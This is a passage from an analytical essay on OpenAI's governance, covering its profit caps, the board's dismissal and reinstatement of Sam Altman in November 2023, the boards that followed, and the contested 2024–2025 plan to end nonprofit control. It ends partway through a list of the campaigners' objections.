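OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower caps for later investors, who would be taking less risk. It negotiated each cap separately and declined to reveal Microsoft's. In 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post on an internet forum.

Investors with a lower cap could still receive more money if they invested more. Khosla could receive up to $5 billion on his $50 million investment at a cap of 100 times, while an investor who put in $1 billion at a cap of six times could receive up to $6 billion.

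The same post cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that OpenAI had agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI has not acknowledged this change. If the increases compounded, the $1 billion limit on a $10 million investment would become $1.44 billion after two increases and $1.73 billion after three. If that investment would earn $1.5 billion without a cap, the nonprofit's share would fall from $500 million to $60 million after two increases and to nothing after three. A rising cap would at least give investors less reason to hurry, since the limit on their returns would grow while they waited, but the extra money would come out of the nonprofit's share.

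In 2019, OpenAI told investors and the public that it might update the structure as the world changed. The cap was a term in a contract, and the people who would benefit from money above the cap had no part in negotiating it. The recapitalization in October 2025 ended the cap.

### Money, computing power and staff

The contracts bound existing investors but did not require anyone to invest again. A fund considering the next round could decline or ask for better terms. If OpenAI did agree to raise the caps, that would be a good example of investors getting better terms this way, because their existing contracts gave them no right to a higher cap.

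OpenAI's need for money grew as the company did. Windows Central, citing The Register, reported that Microsoft's accounts suggest OpenAI might have lost about $11.5 billion in the three months to September 2025, nearly as much as Microsoft had paid in since 2019. The comparison is rough because an accounting loss can include non-cash costs, but a company with losses on this scale cannot ignore its investors for long.

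OpenAI's leaders later treated the board's freedom from investors as a defect. In December 2024, explaining its restructuring plan, OpenAI complained that the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Not for Private Gain replied that the directors could already consider those interests whenever doing so advanced the charitable purpose. The reply describes the 2019 rules more accurately, since they let the board please investors as a means to the mission but not for their own sake. But this distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because directors who believe that OpenAI must build AGI itself, and that this takes billions of dollars, can honestly defend many concessions to investors as steps toward the mission.

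Microsoft could put pressure on the board as an investor, as the supplier of cloud computing and as the preferred partner for selling the technology. OpenAI needed computing power to train and run large models, and replacing a supplier at that scale would take time. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who argues that large technology companies may use this kind of influence over AI startups at the expense of safety. Microsoft's influence could matter even without a threat, because the directors could work out what they would lose in a quarrel.

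The staff were also in a strong position. OpenAI had recruited them by promising a stake in its success, and the purple box applied to them as it did to investors. But they could still resign, and although the board could replace one unhappy researcher fairly easily, it could hardly replace a whole laboratory.

Employees, too, could make money from their shares before OpenAI made a profit. In September 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares (cited in Aprill and colleagues). The money from such a sale goes to existing shareholders, and the price depends on buyers' confidence in the company. Employees and investors both had a great deal to lose when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

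## November 2023: the board dismisses Sam Altman and takes him back

In mid-November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was the company's president and the board's chairman, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three did not work for OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University centre that studies security and new technology. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman and to remove both him and Brockman from the board.

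When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held no equity in the company. Sutskever did hold equity, and at the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

### The memo

In an October 2025 deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board did, but that it had not seemed feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. During 2023, Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left the board for separate reasons. That left six directors, so four votes were enough for a majority.

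The outside directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and later confirmed to the jury that it accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). He got most of the screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in a self-deleting email and did not tell Altman, because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

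The directors also disagreed about whether Toner should stay on the board. In October 2023 she had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley later testified that Altman had lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, the board could have split three to three.

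### Five days

On Friday 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when Sutskever told him on a video call that the board was firing him. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice of the announcement.

The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. The board expected Brockman to stay at the company without his board seat, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted a report by The Information that three more people were leaving, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

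Over the weekend, Thrive Capital, the largest investor after Microsoft, worked to get Altman and Brockman reinstated and discussed this with Microsoft. The investment firm Tiger Global also joined the campaign, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Altman had flown home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to a New Yorker investigation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. His phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. On one call the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the line remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the magazine he did not recall saying it.

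Meanwhile, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, would have taken over the leadership. OpenAI had warned its investors about this kind of merger. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more open to it. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

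On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was by then trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. It also said OpenAI's staff would be welcome there, according to wire reports reposted by the blog plawiuk (2023).

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

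Altman and the board reached an agreement late on the evening of Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman would return as chief executive without a seat on the board, and Brockman would also return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner would leave the board, while D'Angelo would stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. The new board promised an independent investigation.

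### Whether the company's destruction could serve the mission

During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors at a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Employees quoted the remark in their letter as evidence against the board.

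Toner later told the Wall Street Journal that she had been responding to pressure from an OpenAI lawyer, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She called the pressure an "intimidation tactic" and said the dismissal was meant to strengthen OpenAI, Fortune (2023) reported.

Toner's reply was correct about the nonprofit's purpose. The Charter's promise to assist a rival implies that the mission does not require OpenAI to survive. A board that could never risk the company's collapse would also have to give in to anyone who could cause it.

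But it was a poor argument for holding out that week. If the staff had left for Microsoft, they would have kept building the same technology for a company whose directors answer to stockholders, and the nonprofit would have controlled a business with few employees. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

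### What the directors could do in law

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important tasks. He said directors may properly dismiss a chief executive if they conclude that he or she is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra.

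Investors had no vote, so some looked for a way to sue, according to Tong, Hu and Godoy's Reuters report, *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*. Their case would have been difficult because they had signed agreements that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their profits. Altman returned before any of them went to court.

Even the letter did not change the board's legal position. Four directors remained after Altman and Brockman lost their seats. When Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still outnumbered him three to one. They could have kept Shear as chief executive and refused to resign.

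### Why they could not keep to their decision

Thrive had leverage that did not depend on votes, because it was leading a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The deal was in its final stages and might have closed the following month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). Thrive had not yet sent the money, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its next steps. BNN Bloomberg reported that Thrive went ahead with its plans on the assumption that he would come back.

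The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, perhaps more, according to The Information. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The real amounts must have varied widely, and some of the sellers were investors. Still, many employees were weeks away from turning paper wealth into cash, and the directors' decision had put that at risk.

Microsoft's offer let OpenAI's employees threaten to leave together without facing unemployment or a long interruption to their work. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised them jobs that matched their pay. Few other employers could have given them the computing power they needed, but Microsoft already ran the supercomputers that OpenAI used and had a licence to its technology.

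The offer also alarmed the other investors. If Altman and the staff moved to Microsoft, the venture capital funds would hold stakes in a company that might be worthless, as Mathews (2023) reported in Fortune. Microsoft would at least have the people. The funds therefore had even more reason to press for Altman's return to OpenAI.

By Monday the directors could not uphold Altman's dismissal without losing nearly all of OpenAI's employees. About 70 had not signed the letter. Shear would have had to rebuild the company with them, find new investors after the old ones had lost their money, and rely for computing power on Microsoft, which would by then employ his former staff. Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters that employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists who had helped fund the company. He was right, although investors had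 given the employees much of that leverage by holding back payment and offering them jobs.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had his own reasons to prefer a settlement. According to GeekWire, he testified in 2026 that investing in OpenAI had been a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI. Microsoft had come to depend on OpenAI for much of its core technology. Nadella also feared that OpenAI's employees would leave en masse, which he said would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft", The American Bazaar reported.

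Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed. People familiar with the company's thinking told Bloomberg that Microsoft would accept Altman's return to OpenAI if the directors resigned and the governance changed to prevent a repeat. On the day of the letter, Nadella said publicly that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). At the trial he denied demanding that OpenAI reinstate Altman, according to People Matters. That may well be true, because he had no need to demand anything once he had offered jobs to the staff.

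### Whether money decided it

One explanation of the crisis is that financial interests overrode the mission. The timing supports this, since the directors dismissed Altman just before employees were due to receive a large payment, and almost all the employees turned against the board. Thrive and Microsoft, which had billions at stake, both worked for Altman's return.

The employees' motives are harder to establish. An employee might have signed the letter because they wanted the share sale to go through, because they trusted Altman, or because they believed in OpenAI's mission and thought the board was about to wreck the only organisation pursuing it. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI at the time, testified for Musk that the company had become more focused on products during her years there. Her testimony makes a commercial motive more plausible, but it is weak evidence of why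 any particular employee signed.

Sutskever had one of the more valuable stakes in the company and voted to dismiss Altman anyway. In the deposition he said he had not worried about losing his equity that weekend, and he told the jury he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. He was describing his own motives years later, while he still owned the stake. But he had taken a large financial risk by voting as he did, which gives his account some weight.

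Murati gave a similar reason in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. Both had serious complaints about Altman but concluded that the company could not survive without him.

Nine in ten employees probably would not have signed the letter within a day or so if signing had threatened their savings and a failed protest had left them without work. The investors had aligned employees' financial interests with their loyalty to Altman, and the directors had given employees almost no reason to act against either.

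### Secrecy and poor preparation

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but did not release the full report. The summary criticised the old board for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without giving important partners advance notice, making a full inquiry or letting him answer its concerns. According to the summary, the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

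In his deposition, Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several employees, but he knew of nobody who had followed this up. He had repeated claims about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs that he had heard only from Murati, and had not thought to check them. He had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal.

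The directors had a reason for secrecy. If Altman misled people and played them off against each other, a long and open inquiry would have given him time to do the same to the directors. His response to the dismissal suggests the worry was reasonable. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

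But once the directors had announced the dismissal, they no longer needed surprise and could have explained their reasons to the staff, with examples. Instead, employees had to choose between a popular chief executive and four directors who would not tell them what he had done. The directors could also have spoken to Microsoft, whose computers the company ran on. Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and he called the board's handling of the matter "amateur city", according to GeekWire.

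Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, might have changed that. In 2026 she testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But in November 2023 the staff saw Murati, their interim chief executive, trying to bring Altman back. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she would decide the outcome herself.

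Better preparation would have improved the board's chances, but it might not have been enough, because Thrive could still have withheld its money and Microsoft could still have offered the staff jobs. An explanation, however, could have divided the staff. If a third or half of them had refused to sign the letter threatening to resign, the directors would have had a company left to govern, and Microsoft would have had less to gain by hiring the rest.

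### Honesty and safety

Later evidence suggests that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust. WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. Toner had already told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the reason was trust and not AI safety. In the first days after the dismissal, many people had assumed that the board acted out of fear of AI itself. Reuters reported on 22 November that several researchers had written to the directors about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, and two of its sources called the letter a factor in the dismissal.

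The directors have since described that loss of trust in more detail. In an interview, Toner said they learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched in November 2022 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also accused Altman of failing to tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, and of giving them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. In 2026 she testified that by the time of ChatGPT she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", as the Daily Journal quoted her. McCauley described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour and "real doubts" about whether the directors could believe him.

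Altman denied the central charge, telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to California Insider. He blamed the conflict on misunderstandings. The jury decided the case on timing, so it made no finding about who was right.

Honesty and safety were hard to separate, because most of what the directors knew about the company's code and models came from its managers. If they could not believe the chief executive, they could not tell whether a model was safe, even if no particular model had caused alarm. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the directors were not getting the information they needed to make sure that the company did the right thing. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

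Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one. Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be harmless. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about it, he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had believed Murati's account and had asked nobody else.

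WilmerHale's finding is consistent with the directors' own account. It rules out a dispute over a dangerous product as the reason for the dismissal, but it does not show that the directors were wrong to think they could no longer oversee safety under Altman.

WilmerHale also concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, though his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). OpenAI nevertheless presented the review as a vindication of Altman and Brockman, and the new board expressed full confidence in both.

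The committee that oversaw the review was not wholly detached. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis they had come to settle. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how fairly they summarised WilmerHale's findings.

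### Who chose the new board

Because the board elected its own members, the directors who had dismissed Altman also had to approve their successors. They won concessions: Altman had to give up his board seat for the time being, D'Angelo kept his, and there was to be an investigation. 9to5Mac (2024) quoted one explanation for D'Angelo's place on the board, that Quora was a large customer of OpenAI and OpenAI found it helpful to have a customer there.

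Altman consulted Microsoft as he negotiated the other names. On 21 November he texted with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about possible directors. Musk's lawyers later showed the jury the messages, and GeekWire described them once the names were public. Scott answered the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no". Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors.

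That evening Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" and too risky. Altman was not happy with the arrangement either, but he wanted to save the company and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft had put forward 13 or 14 candidates, and none of them joined the board at first, according to The American Bazaar. This is fair evidence that Microsoft did not pick the new directors. But before the agreement was final, Altman asked Microsoft, an investor without a vote, whether it could accept the people who would control the charity, a question that makes sense only if Microsoft's refusal would have mattered.

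When asked why he had suggested nobody with a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Campbell testified that she had worried that the new directors did not have the safety experience of those they replaced.

The board grew in March 2024, when Altman regained his seat and three new directors joined.

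| Date | Members of the nonprofit board |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the agreement of 21–22 November | Taylor (chairman), Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | Taylor (chairman), Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, and Nadella had suggested her in the November messages. Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board said that the new members had led global organisations and dealt with regulators. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and created a committee on mission and strategy. The hotline addressed a weakness, since the old directors had learned much of what they knew from private conversations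 and a colleague's screenshots.

Later in 2024, the board added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter brought some of the technical knowledge of AI safety that Campbell had found missing.

### Microsoft's observer

OpenAI announced at the end of November 2023 that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the nonprofit board, who could attend meetings and read confidential papers. Microsoft's main complaint had been that it was taken by surprise, and the seat made it more likely to hear about trouble early. This was not guaranteed, because a later board could have met without the observer, just as the four directors who dismissed Altman had kept their plans from their own chairman.

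Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that it no longer needed an observer. Competition authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States were by then examining the partnership, and the seat made it harder for Microsoft to argue that it had no influence over OpenAI. OpenAI decided to have no board observers and said it would instead hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors, including Microsoft and Thrive.

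## 2024 to 2026: the plan to end nonprofit control and the challenges to it

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would stop controlling the operating company. The company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit would exchange its financial interest for shares in the PBC, at a value determined by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would also hire its own leaders and staff and spend its money on health care, education and science.

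OpenAI had chosen not to become a PBC in 2019. According to Not for Private Gain, Brockman was asked why online that March and answered that OpenAI had needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit. The December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. It did not mention the profit cap or the clause that kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence, but Fortune (2024) expected both to change. The Financial Times had reported three weeks earlier that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing whether to drop the AGI clause. Altman denied rumours that he would receive 7% of the new company.

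### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's argument started with the cost of AI. By its own count, it had raised $137 million in cash donations, about 1.4% of the roughly $10 billion it had estimated in 2019 for building AGI. By the end of 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said it once again needed more than it had imagined. In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions.

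Investors had that kind of money, but OpenAI said that at this scale they wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In a court filing of April 2025, it pointed out that all its significant competitors could offer investors and employees ordinary shares. This gave both funds and researchers a reason to prefer a rival, where their profit would have no limit.

Altman also argued that the profit cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. The cap was meant to capture an enormous windfall, which a company with strong competitors is less likely to earn. But if profits above the cap were unlikely, investors would have lost little by leaving it in place. They insisted on removing it, which suggests they thought it might well cost them money, particularly the later investors, whose caps were much lower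 than 100 times their investment.

OpenAI also argued that the plan would let the nonprofit do more charitable work. The nonprofit had made grants of about $2.6 million in its 2023 fiscal year. OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the nonprofit "easily do more than control the for-profit", and promised that the plan would create one of the best-resourced charities in history. The PBC would keep the mission as its stated public benefit. On this view, humanity would benefit from both a company with enough capital to build AGI and a charity with billions of dollars to give away.

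Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, worried that with that division of labour, a wealthy nonprofit would make it easier for the PBC to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). A charity can pay for many good things without influencing the decisions that matter most for the mission, such as how much testing a model gets and who can afford to use it.

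### Funding that depended on the change

OpenAI had accepted money on condition that it restructure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. On 31 March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In its April court filing, OpenAI said that recent investors had insisted on terms "freeing them from certain funding commitments or allowing redemption of invested funds with interest" if it failed to simplify its capital structure.

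These terms are good evidence that investors wanted the change, but weaker evidence that the mission required it, because OpenAI had agreed to them. By signing, its leaders made it very expensive for the nonprofit to refuse the change, and could then cite the expense as a reason to go ahead. The campaigners asked the attorneys general to find out whether the board had formally approved a funding round with such conditions, and what the directors knew at the time.

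OpenAI's filing also describes the conditions as concerning its capital structure, which determines how profit is divided. Investors could have held ordinary shares with no profit cap while the nonprofit kept choosing the directors. Not for Private Gain argued that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying the capital structure required ending nonprofit control. Events in May supported this argument, when OpenAI decided to drop the cap and keep the nonprofit in control, and SoftBank did not pull out.

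### Why a fair price might not be enough

The campaigners had set out their objections in an open letter of 17 April 2025 to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. The signatories included three Nobel laureates (the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton) and ten former OpenAI employees. Their central claim was that the nonprofit should not sell control of OpenAI at any price. The reasoning went like this:

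1. The nonprofit's legal purpose is for AGI to benefit humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose and is subordinate to it. Brockman had made the point himself in 2019, when he said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI".
2. Control over a leading developer serves this purpose directly. The nonprofit's directors can decide how the company develops its technology and who gets to use it, and they must decide in the public's interest.
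3. Money cannot buy a comparable influence. In theory the nonprofit could take the proceeds and buy its way into another leading company, but by 2025 no one could buy as much influence over AGI as the nonprofit already had.
4. So even if the nonprofit received full market value, the exchange would leave it less able to do what it exists to do.

The campaigners compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

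The law does not let the nonprofit's directors redirect its wealth to hospitals and schools merely because they think that would do more good. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a 1977 California case that the letter cites, a charity had leased out its hospital and wanted to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The clinics might have done more good, but the court held that the charity had to keep to its purpose, which was to run a hospital. OpenAI's proposal to spend money on health care and education raises the same difficulty unless the nonprofit can connect the spending to AGI.

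The campaigners also relied on a dispute over the Hershey chocolate company. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls Hershey tried to sell its stake, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale. A state court sided with him and doubted that even a premium for control would make up for the loss. OpenAI's nonprofit had a better reason to keep control than Hershey's trust. The trust funds a school, which could run equally well on money from other investments, while the nonprofit's purpose concerns the technology its company builds. However, the Pennsylvania court's view does not bind Delaware judges.

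Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. A foundation with tens of billions of dollars could pay for a lot of safety research, independent testing and lobbying for regulation, and it could work on every developer's models instead of one company's. Whether that would do more for humanity than control of OpenAI depends on how well the board would use that control, and the letter contains evidence that the board might use it badly.

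### What Oberly v. Kirby adds

The campaigners cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, a case about the Kirby family's foundation, to argue that the plan was unlawful as well as unwise. In that case, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Any action that posed a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the charity's legal powers. The court added in a footnote that such a transaction would not be binding even if directors with no personal interest in it had approved it.

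Directors accused of breaching their duty usually answer that they were independent, took advice and got a fair price. That defense fails if the transaction is beyond the charity's powers. The campaigners argued that handing control of AGI to a company with no enforceable duty to the public would be beyond the powers of OpenAI's nonprofit.

The same opinion also helps OpenAI. Just before the passage about the special duty, the court said that judges may not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decision when it is valid on its face. The attorney general lost the case, even though the foundation had swapped most of its assets.

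This precedent is weaker for OpenAI because the two charities used their holdings differently. The Kirby foundation gave money away, and its Alleghany stock was only a source of money, so American Express stock did just as well. OpenAI's nonprofit would have exchanged control of the company for an investment. Still, a Delaware judge would have had to decide whether the threat to the mission was "palpable", and OpenAI's directors would have said that the real threat was falling behind for lack of capital. No court has ruled on how *Oberly* applies to OpenAI.

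### Whether the control was worth keeping

In November 2023 the board had used its most important power, dismissing the chief executive, but had to reinstate him within five days. If investors and employees could force that reversal, the nonprofit's control may have been worth much less than the campaigners supposed, and giving it up for billions of dollars might have been a good bargain.

The campaigners' own list of complaints supports this. They said that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date, cut the time for testing, broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to its AGI safety team, and pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. All of this happened while the nonprofit was fully in control. The campaigners reply in a footnote to the letter that when a company breaks an enforceable commitment, the remedy is to enforce the commitment, not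 to remove it.

That reply is correct but incomplete, because someone has to do the enforcing. The nonprofit's directors could have voted down the December plan, but they had proposed it themselves. The campaigners knew this was a problem, so they asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, ensure that most directors had no interest in the company's profits, and give the board its own staff, budget and reliable information.

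Unreliable control can still be valuable. Suppose the board could stop a disastrous release only one time in ten. If the disaster were bad enough, that chance of preventing it could be worth more than anything the nonprofit might buy with the proceeds from giving up control. The board's chances might also be better than the events of 2023 suggest. The directors at that time tried to remove a popular chief executive without telling the staff why. A board that delayed one model and published its evidence of danger would be asking much less of its employees.

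Nonprofit control also let the attorneys general challenge the company's conduct by enforcing the nonprofit's duties, even if the board was unwilling to act. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have been just another shareholder, and the two states would have lost most of that power. Keeping that power seems the best reason for leaving the nonprofit in charge after 2023, since the attorneys general turned out to be more willing than the directors to defend the nonprofit's control.

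### Musk's bid

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later, and Taylor, its chairman, said OpenAI was not for sale.

Musk's offer shows how hard it would be to set a fair price for control. The nonprofit had three things to sell: its ordinary stake, the right to all profits above the caps, and control. The stake, reportedly about 2%, was worth roughly $3 billion at the latest valuation of $157 billion. The right to profits above the caps might be worth nothing or more than everything else combined. Musk was offering more than thirty times the value of the stake, but nobody could tell how much of the difference was for those profits and how much was for control.

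The price of control also depends on what the buyer plans to do with it. Musk owned xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors, and could have gained by merging the two or by holding OpenAI back. A buyer who planned to ignore the mission could afford to pay more than one who planned to respect it, because ignoring it would be more profitable. If the nonprofit took the highest offer, it might sell to the buyer who would do humanity the most harm.

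The board therefore had a good reason to refuse Musk, but that reason was hard to reconcile with the December plan. If the directors thought no price could justify giving up control, they should not have been planning to give it up. Otherwise, they needed to explain why they had turned down $97.4 billion and what they expected to get instead. OpenAI could answer that it was reorganising its own company under the same mission, not selling to a rival. Even so, the plan put no value on control. According to Not for Private Gain, the nonprofit would merely have swapped its financial interest for shares, and might have received nothing for the power it was losing.

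The bid may not have been serious. Two days after Musk made it, his lawyers told the court hearing his lawsuit that he would withdraw it if the board preserved the charity's mission and stopped the conversion. OpenAI later called it a sham. Whether or not it was, any regulator could now ask why the nonprofit should accept less than Musk had offered. Within a week the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was thinking of giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover, as Not for Private Gain noted in a second letter. Such rights can also keep a charity in control when it holds only a minority of the shares.

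### Why OpenAI changed course

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would continue to control the operating company after all. The company would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC), remove its cap on profits, and give everyone ordinary stock. The nonprofit would also be a large shareholder. OpenAI (2025) said the board made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

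A judge had warned in March that the conversion might do serious harm, and in April former employees had asked to file a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit. But pressure from the attorneys general probably mattered most, because they did not have to prove they were entitled to sue. They could have asked a court to block the restructuring, as Pennsylvania's attorney general had done over Hershey, and Jennings could have built her case on *Oberly*. They could also demand documents, and Delaware could have taken action against the directors themselves.

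The attorneys general might have lost in court, given how much *Oberly* leaves to a charity's directors, but they did not need to win. SoftBank could cut its investment by up to $20 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by 31 December, and a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than that. The investors' deadline, which had put pressure on the board to restructure, also gave the attorneys general a strong bargaining position on the terms.

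The campaigners welcomed the announcement but thought the nonprofit might keep control in name only. In their letter of May 2025 they gave three reasons:

- **Duties.** The old operating agreement put the mission above profit. The directors of an ordinary PBC only have to balance the two.
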